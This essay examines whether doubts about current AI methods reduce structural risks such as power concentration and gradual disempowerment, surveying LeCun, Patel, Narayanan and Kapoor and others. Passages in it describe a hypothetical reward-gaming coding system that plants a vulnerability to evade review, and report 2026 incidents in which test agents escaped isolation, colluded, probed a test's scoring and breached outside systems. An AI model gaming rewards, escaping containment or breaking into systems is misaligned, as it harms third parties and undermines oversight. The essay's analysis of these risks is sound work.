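# Does doubt about dangerous AI agents bear on structural AI risk?

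## What is structural AI risk, and how does it differ from danger from AI agents?

Structural AI risk is the danger that artificial intelligence does harm by changing incentives, competition and the distribution of power in a society. This can happen without any machine malfunctioning or anyone being at fault. For example, firms might stop needing most workers, or the military balance might shift so that every state has more reason to strike first. Much of the public argument about AI is instead about agents, machines that might pursue unwanted aims and escape human control. Some researchers doubt that current methods, chiefly large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) and their extensions, will produce such a machine. That view, paradigm skepticism for short, matters to anyone worried about dangerous agents. It is harder to say whether it gives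 anyone a reason to worry less about structural harm, and the answer depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur.

### Agents, accidents and misuse

Agent risk is the danger that an AI system causes great harm by pursuing aims its operators did not intend, a mismatch called misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system that writes code and earns reward for every contribution that goes live. It learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and once it has wider permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it publish later work without review. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what someone who intends harm tells it to do, such as helping a hacker attack a power station.

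"Accident" is an older and broader term for the unintended cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. This covers both a self-driving car that misreads the road and a scheming superintelligence, so agent risk is an extreme form of accident risk. Someone can doubt that dangerous agents will ever exist and still expect many other accidents.

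### What the two perspectives leave out

By 2019, most discussions of AI policy divided dangers into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both perspectives tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when a system fails or a person abuses it, even though the chain of causes is often much longer. The remedies then tend to address that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders.

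The article's example is the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so mobilisation had to be fast and all-or-nothing. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as the article notes, but the example shows the kind of cause that the other two perspectives leave out.

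A rough test for structural risk is whether the danger would drop much if one careless engineer or malicious user behaved better. If it would, accident or misuse describes the case well enough. But in many situations the risk would stay about the same, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Six years later, Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, used nearly the same test and added that changing "one system's alignment" would not prevent a structural harm either. Even a perfectly obedient AI system would not prevent harm that comes from what many people and organisations have reason to do with their obedient systems.

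The structural perspective looks at influence in two directions. In one, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after being attacked. AI that collects and processes data better might let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them first. A state that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also point out that AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were involved in it.

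Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed brittle vision software, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. They did so because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

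Structural risks that start in social structures and those that start in AI systems can reinforce each other. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks into these two kinds and a third, harmful feedback loops.

### One event, several causes

The Uber crash is hard to put in one category. Somebody made a bad decision about a brake, which sounds like an accident, but incentives pushed them towards it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, handles such cases by treating "structural" as a perspective on causes. Any risk may have structural causes, meaning incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful, alongside other causes. Suppose a laboratory releases a language model because its researchers need publications, nobody checks it properly,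 and a propagandist then uses it to flood a country with lies. Incentives, carelessness and malice all contributed. In a later comment, the post's author added that sorting risks by what is "mostly" to blame seemed unnecessary, since it is unclear what "mostly" means.

Large public assessments still sort risks into categories, which is fine as long as the categories can overlap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups AI risks under misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last arising from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and warns that a risk may belong to more than one category.

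David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", more sharply. ("X-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and some who almost certainly did, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

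Several readers objected, mainly to Krueger's interpretation of the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that he associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a word for AI doing things its designers never wanted, even if the designers had been reckless. But he agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy, and gave an example that fits neither category, in which two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to win, and the two systems kill everyone in the attempt. The systems did what the generals asked, and Byrnes would not call either side's conduct misuse.

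So the dispute over terms does not undermine the main objection, that two labels do not cover all the risks. Krueger's claim that the large majority of AI x-risk is "structural" is harder to defend. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which he recommends as a primer, explains that such proportions make no sense if "structural" is a perspective that applies to any risk. A charitable reading of his claim is that bad incentives play a large part in most of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

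He also warns against equating structural risk with risk that involves no out-of-control AI, which matters for what follows from paradigm skepticism. In some of the best-known structural stories, firms and armies hand more and more control to increasingly advanced systems because anyone who holds back loses. The pressure to hand over control is structural, but what the systems then do with it may be agent risk in the full sense. Skepticism about agents therefore bears on what the systems do with control, but perhaps not on the pressure to give it to them.

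### Who holds power at the end

The two structural dangers that come up most often in this debate are easiest to tell apart by who ends up in charge.

At its extreme, power concentration means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She sees three routes towards this, which could reinforce each other. People could use AI to seize an institution outright, for instance through military systems secretly loyal to one person. A company or country could grow so rich that existing institutions cannot restrain it. Or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a somewhat different definition. The group needs only enough power to severely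 disempower a majority, but its position must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

People disagree about whether anyone has to intend power concentration for it to happen. *New 80k problem profile* reports that some people mostly fear deliberate seizures of power, while others fear economic forces that empower a few who never set out to rule. Shah and colleagues mention power concentrating in the hands of those who control AI under misuse, and list the stability of dictatorships under structural risk. But they define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, and structural risks as harms that no one intends, so a developer who deliberately turned the company's own system on the public would fit neither definition. They say that their areas are not exhaustive, but this is a fairly large gap.

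*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, the state and culture until people as a whole can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. No group of people wins, but the disempowerment comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people may keep considerable wealth while their share of influence over the economy shrinks, and the economy looks prosperous by the usual measures. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

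Gradual disempowerment differs from agent risk in how it happens, since a sudden takeover by a misaligned system would also leave no people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues assume no abrupt jump in capabilities and no coordinated power grab by the machines. They do assume that capabilities keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of this kind share, and a skeptic might well want to question that assumption first.

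The two dangers can also begin in the same way. Hadshar and Kulveit et al. both describe governments that live on revenue from AI, no longer need their citizens' work, and so lose a practical reason to look after them. The result is power concentration if a handful of company heads end up directing such a government, and gradual disempowerment if all humans gradually lose influence over both the companies and the government. In the early years, an observer might not be able to tell which was under way.

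### Static models and continual learning

Skeptics often point out that today's language models can't learn on the job. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In a static model, the weights stay the same however much people use it. The model can still use new material without changing them. For example, it can answer questions about a contract as long as the text remains in its context, the stretch of text it can process at once. Other software can also store notes and feed them back in later.

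A system with continual learning would make lasting improvements from experience while in use, without waiting for its developer to train a new version. A new clerk improves this way over the first year, learning which clients need chasing and no longer repeating a mistake after someone explains it.

"Static" is a slightly misleading word, though. A model with fixed weights can run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses another, and engineers already call that an agent. The developer can also retrain or replace a static model. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI's advantages over human labour include that firms can copy a system for the cost of the computing and retrain it quickly for new tasks. Neither advantage requires the system to learn while at work.

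### Two ways for one doubt to bear on another

The question of whether paradigm skepticism bears on structural risk combines two questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the other.

Doubt about dangerous AI agents bears logically on a structural harm if the argument for that harm rests on a premise the skeptic denies. The argument in the nuclear example seems not to. It needs better processing of data about missiles and submarines, which someone can accept while denying that language models will ever become dangerous agents. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also avoids depending on such a premise, by looking for indirect paths from narrow AI to existential risk without assuming artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The argument for gradual disempowerment is a harder case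 because it needs AI that can compete with people in almost every social function, and it is not obvious how much of that the skeptic has to deny.

The skeptic's thesis, S, bears evidentially on a structural harm, H, if P(H | S), the probability of the harm given that the skeptic is right, differs from P(H), the probability one gave it before settling whether S is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks S is as likely to be true as false, and gives the harm a 20 percent chance if S is false and a 10 percent chance if S is true. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 percent. If they become convinced of S, their estimate falls to 10 percent, a risk most people would still take seriously.

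Either sense can hold without the other. An argument for H may fail because it depends on capable agents, while H stays nearly as likely as before because it can come about in other ways. Or an argument may contain no premise about agents, yet accepting S may still lower the probability of H. For example, if language models disappoint, investors may lose interest in AI as a whole, and the money for tracking submarines may disappear with the rest. The definition also allows P(H | S) to be higher than P(H). Whether it is depends on how people behave around AI systems that are useful and widely used but never become the agents that others feared.

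## What do skeptics of current AI methods doubt, and how have the doubts fared?

So far S has stood for the skeptic's thesis, but people known as AI skeptics hold at least five different views. Some say that static models cannot learn on the job. Others say that language models have no working picture of the world and so cannot plan, or that they become unreliable outside familiar cases. Still others say that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, or that AI will change society slowly because people and organisations adopt it slowly. Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the other four, and the views have fared quite differently since 2025.

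### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, came to his doubt by trying to use language models in his work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending probably more than a hundred hours on small tools to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they did not improve with practice. A human editor gradually learns what an audience likes. A model can learn some of this within a session but forgets it when the session ends.

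Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has to play straight from them. Nobody would learn that way, however good the notes were. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even though models could already do many of the separate tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has much the same complaint. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he said that companies would like an agent they can treat as an employee or an intern, but that today's agents don't remember what people tell them. He compares what a model absorbed in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context to working memory. Patel gave a rough estimate of the difference for Meta's Llama 3. The version with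 70 billion weights was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so it stores about 0.07 bits per training token. While running, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This may be part of why a model with fixed weights can seem to learn quickly during a conversation but retain nothing afterwards.

Richard Sutton's objection goes further. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, but never finds out what happens in the world as a result. He also argued that it has no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. Patel objected that laboratories now also train models on mathematics problems, where getting the answer right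 looks like a goal, and that these models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He concedes quite a lot here, because a machine can also check much of the work in software.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that he thought the gap between human and machine learning was one of degree. In his view, AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done well and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful work. On software tasks, he wrote, AI systems could not yet match people who had three hours, usually because the systems were bad agents or got confused.

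That obstacle has since shrunk a lot. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

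These figures have limits. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and few firms could leave a worker unsupervised who finishes only half of the assignments. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed successfully. A set of separate tasks also cannot measure what Patel wanted to know, which was whether an AI video editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a person would.

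The skeptics' description still looks broadly right on continual learning itself. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton again complained that the weights of language models never change in use. He thinks researchers can overcome catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, but he was talking to investors and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. In December 2025, in text that appears on a comments page of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

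It is less clear how much depends on this. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that laboratories' spending on training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. This dilemma seems too neat, because a laboratory that teaches a model to use a spreadsheet pays for the lesson only once and can then copy the model as often as it likes. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates very quickly, suggested another way around the dilemma in reply to an earlier essay by Patel. Developers could retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on what happened at work. The model would still be static between updates, but an employer might not care.

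### Picturing the world and planning

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist before he co-founded AMI Labs. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript of a public conversation, he said that language models are not good enough at understanding the physical world, remembering persistently, reasoning or planning. He describes planning as dependent on a world model, a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a world model can compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the action with the best one.

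LeCun gives two main reasons why language models fall short. One is that they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model giving a yes-or-no answer does as much computation for an easy question as for a hard one. The other is that text carries too little information about reality. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he estimates that all the public text on the internet amounts to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years. Simply training a model to predict video doesn't solve this, because nobody can predict every detail of a scene, such as the texture of a carpet. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the scene that leaves out such details.

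The argument about computation has held up poorly. Each token still takes the same amount of computation, but models now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and can write more for harder problems. They also use outside tools. LeCun could reasonably answer that producing text is different from searching through imagined outcomes. Still, the models' record in mathematics and programming makes it hard to argue that they can't reason in any useful sense. In October 2026, he acknowledged that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but said that the physical world is the hard part, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). No robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours.

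Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reported on a late-October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the claim holds up, it is evidence against relying on size alone. It would not show how much an agent can do with a poor picture of the world, which matters more to whether such agents are dangerous.

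The same two researchers and Kerda Varaku followed with a second paper in November. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), an opinion column, illustrates the paper's problem with a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. The problem is to work out where the boat would have ended up if it had steered differently in the same current. The paper argues that a world model trained only on what happened cannot answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. It proposes using the observed outcome as a clue to the current, then combining that clue with the model's predictions for other actions. With this method, predictions in four physics simulators accounted for 86 to 96 percent of the variation in the alternative outcomes, up from 38 to 46 percent.

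Independent experts have not yet reviewed the paper. It also identifies a limit of world models, including LeCun's own kind of system, so it provides little evidence about what language models can never do. The doubt about physical understanding has held up fairly well, but the broader doubt about reasoning and planning has not. An agent that works entirely through computers may not need the physical understanding required for household tasks.

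### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well when a new case resembles those in their training data and often fail when it doesn't. He made this argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), years before ChatGPT. Karpathy similarly thinks that today's agents are not very good at going beyond what the internet covers. He suspects that they rely too much on remembered knowledge and might do better with less of it.

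A fair test of this doubt needs problems that a model cannot have met before. ARC-AGI-3 attempts to provide them through small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and which people can solve completely. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the best models scored about half a percent. That September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the new model scored 62.7 percent with standard surrounding software, and 99.9 percent with software that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

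That rise weakens the doubt at least somewhat. But the gap between the two September scores suggests that performance in new situations still depends heavily on the set-up, and a game with hidden rules is much tidier than a hospital or a war. Marcus disputed that month that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His strongest argument now is probably about reliability rather than ability, because a system may solve many unfamiliar problems and still fail unpredictably too often to be trusted on its own.

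### No drive to dominate

LeCun's best-known reason for not fearing AI concerns its motives and does not depend on the limits of language models. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status. But intelligence is only a means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Orangutans, for example, are clever but mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. They argued that machines never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct and will pursue whatever goals people set for them.

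This argument applies to any AI, however capable, so a person could accept it and still expect superintelligence next year. The usual reply is that danger doesn't require a drive to dominate. A system with almost any goal may have reason to gather resources, avoid interference or get round a restriction, because these help it reach the goal. For example, the code-writing system that Shah and colleagues imagined could get round its reviewers without hating them.

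LeCun answers that engineers will make AI safe, much as they make jet airliners safe, by building in objectives and guardrails. According to Digital Watch, he also acknowledged that how to design them is still unsolved. So the argument from evolution removes one reason to expect trouble, but the rest of his confidence depends on unfinished engineering.

In 2026, the behaviour of the laboratories' own agents gave some reason to question this. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back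 to April, as the Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) connected the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

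According to METR, the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. This is almost exactly what one would expect if LeCun were right about motives but wrong to be reassured. That purpose is nothing like an ape's in fighting for rank, yet the agents still broke into another company's systems.

These cases are limited evidence. Several began in tests that asked the models to hack something, so the step from permitted to forbidden targets was shorter than it would be in an office, and breaking into a computer system is much less than overpowering a society. But the cases do count against the version of paradigm skepticism that says language models are too inept to be dangerous when they act on their own. LeCun never quite said that. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April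 2026 lecture in which he complained that almost no current agents could predict the outcome of their actions, and added that this might make them dangerous.

### Doubting the route or the arrival

None of the paradigm skeptics quoted so far, with the possible exception of Marcus, gives much reason to think that very capable AI will remain far off. LeCun has "no doubt" that machines will match or surpass human intelligence in almost all domains. In July 2025 he said that it would take at least five years, and possibly ten or more, just to get on a good path. The following April he again gave five years as the very best case, so his estimate had not shortened in nine months. Karpathy calls the remaining problems with agents tractable and estimates that working through them will take about a decade, which he describes as an intuition from watching earlier predictions.

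Patel's timeline is shorter than his complaints might suggest. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected AI's abilities to jump at that point, because every copy of such a system could share what it learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and it might become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. He still thought it sensible to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028. By December he no longer expected runaway gains for whoever first made progress on continual learning, because he thought the early versions would be partial.

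The starkest case is Steven Byrnes, who argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of essays, that language models will not grow into superintelligence. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI capability.) He expects superintelligence to come from a method that works more like the human brain and learns continually. Such a method might need relatively little computing power, so a small group could go quickly from an unimpressive prototype to something far beyond human ability. He also expects the result to be ruthless by default, because a system that learned mainly by pursuing reward would lack the restraint that language models get from imitating people.

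Byrnes's position is consistent, even if one disagrees with him about how suddenly this would happen or how hard such a system would be to control. So someone can fully accept paradigm skepticism and be more frightened of AI agents than most people who reject it. The thesis concerns only current methods. Concluding that dangerous agents will never exist, or won't exist for a long time, requires a further claim about how soon researchers will find a better method. Karpathy and Patel both admit that their dates for this are rough guesses.

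### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often listed with these skeptics, but they make a different kind of argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both changed a great deal. They expect AI to change society slowly because a new capability must pass through several stages before it has much effect.

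Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. Researchers first develop a capability, here the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt, perhaps to a world in which software is extremely personalised. Each stage has its own speed limit. Making a product reliable takes engineering, and users need time to learn what it is good for. Adaptation may need new laws or a reorganised profession, which no single user can bring about. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

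This view, which may be called diffusion skepticism, is therefore not a form of paradigm skepticism. It doesn't depend on language models having any particular limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Many readers became more sympathetic to their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5. The two found this strange, because neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence about whether their view is right. They also object to being grouped with AI skeptics.

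Capabilities matter somewhat to their argument. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction has not been disproved, but it looks less secure than it did, because the Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already beat the median member of the public and trail only the best human forecasters.

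Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not seem particularly hard. They say a reader can reject this case and still accept what they write about the economy. The 2026 break-ins bear on the claim about control, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though they hardly bear on the claim about adoption. A defender could say that badly configured tests are an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy, but that is less reassuring when the laboratories that know most about these systems make the mistake.

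Adoption figures depend on what one counts. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that millions of people can have access to a capability without using it for anything important. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

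More recent figures for firms show faster adoption and patchy results. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, draws on a Census question on which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Among companies with revenue above a billion dollars, the consultancy McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Software shows the same gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan (2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

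This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, so their claim has probably held up best of the five. But it has had little time to fail, because a much faster decade could still follow a few years of slow effects. Patel explains the delay differently. He argues that large companies have not transformed themselves with language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are too stodgy. If he is right, adoption could speed up abruptly once models learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the law, professional habits and slow institutions to hold it back even then.

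## What do these skeptics say about power and disempowerment?

Most of the best-known skeptics take concerns about AI and power seriously, even though they think that language models are limited or that AI will spread slowly. Several say outright that the real danger lies in who controls AI, and some complain that warnings about dangerous machines make this danger worse. But they have rather different dangers in mind, and hardly any of them discuss gradual disempowerment.

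### Control over what people read and hear

LeCun has ranked the dangers this way in public since at least 2023. In a post on X that year, he told the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that their doomsday scenarios were "preposterous". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he added that their warnings gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, and that the real disaster would be a few companies taking control of AI. Futurism quotes him saying that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He expected that if governments regulated open-source AI, a handful of American and Chinese firms would own the platforms everyone else depends on. On this account, fear of AI agents helps cause structural risk.

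LeCun gave a fuller account of the harm in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He says that people already ask AI assistants questions instead of consulting a primary source or a library. He expects the assistants to move into smart glasses, where they will hear and eventually see whatever the wearer does. He argues that if a few firms build all the assistants, those firms will filter nearly everything people learn about the world, and that no AI system is free of bias. He fears for democracy, and for languages, cultures and political opinions that the firms don't share. In July 2026 he called the concentration of power "by far the biggest danger of AI".

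None of this requires an intelligent machine. A newspaper owner can sway an election with a printing press. In the same speech, LeCun said that language models are "not very smart" and mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment, with programming and mathematics as the exceptions. That low opinion of the models is reasonably consistent with his high estimate of the danger. It would be less consistent with a fear that AI will replace most workers, since a machine that mainly repeats what it has stored would struggle to do most jobs.

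In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which had an interest in this view. It let anyone download its Llama models and could hope to make them a standard for other companies' products, as Google did with Android on phones. The Decoder thought that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements probably reflected his own beliefs. His later actions somewhat support this. He told the UN audience that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in an open model built by partners around the world, but that the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving, he helped start Project Tapestry, a collaboration to build such a model. But his new company, which is betting on a successor to language models, also has an interest in keeping the current leaders from closing the market to newcomers.

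He describes concentration of power as the biggest danger but its cure, open-source AI, as inevitable, which is odd. In the conversation that Digital Watch reported, he said that open-source AI prevents a dangerous concentration of power in a few companies, yet he also expected a small number of open platforms to dominate. At the UN, he said that open platforms would inevitably win because there is market demand for them, as there was for Linux on internet servers. He probably means that they will win unless governments block them, which would explain why he spends so much effort arguing against those who would restrict open models.

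### Existing interests, amplified

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at a similar ranking with less alarm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, lists large-scale risks that fall short of catastrophe, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentration of power, a weaker free press, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian governments. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". The risks arise because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies a society's existing instabilities. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which drew people rapidly into cities, where many worked in harsh conditions. The upheaval helped produce both industrial capitalism and the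 socialist movements that opposed it.

"More important" could mean that the systemic risks are larger if AI is normal technology than if it isn't, or only that they are the biggest risks left once the reader rules out superintelligence. The passage supports the second reading, because it explains where the systemic risks come from but not why they would be greater in a world of slow adoption. A reader who accepts the whole argument might therefore consider a structural harm just as likely as before, but now worry about it most.

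The essay compares this change of focus with work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She distinguishes a decisive existential risk, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken a society's economic and political structures. Narayanan and Kapoor see two differences between her account and theirs. Hers still relies largely on attackers, such as hackers, whereas they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also think the risks they describe are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan ranked the two concerns more bluntly: "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He also made a point there close to LeCun's, that defences against superintelligence can themselves concentrate power.

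In their essay, the two recommended resilience, meaning policies that let institutions adapt to shocks nobody foresaw, as protection against possible catastrophes. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. They expect many surprises because they think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. For example, they cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to describe the world of 2026. They found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate and those about society mostly wrong, and say that he conceded the point. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which they say had not happened by September 2025, while few expected chatbots to draw some users into delusions.

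If they are right about this, it should lower confidence in any detailed story of how AI will change who holds power. It should also lower confidence in their own judgement that the systemic risks are unlikely to be existential, since that is a social forecast too. The guide repeats the essay's comparison with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and decline to say what comes after it. The later stages of gradual disempowerment, when people can no longer influence their institutions, may well lie beyond that point. So their essay gives a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but gives little evidence about whether it will happen eventually.

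### Power from AI that works badly

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, ties its concerns about power less closely to AI's capabilities than LeCun or Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) warns that the industry's plans will disenfranchise large sections of the public "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that it often doesn't. The report calls false statements by language models an intractable problem and describes talk of AGI as a myth that serves the companies claiming to build it.

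Part of the argument is about people subject to automated decisions. A bank, an employer or a court can use software to judge applicants, workers or defendants, who often don't know it exists and can't understand it if they do. If the software makes a mistake, the person has trouble contesting it, and the institution gains power over them even though its judgement has got worse. AI Now says more than a decade of evidence shows this pattern, much of it from before language models. It expects AI agents to further increase workplace surveillance and reduce workers' freedom.

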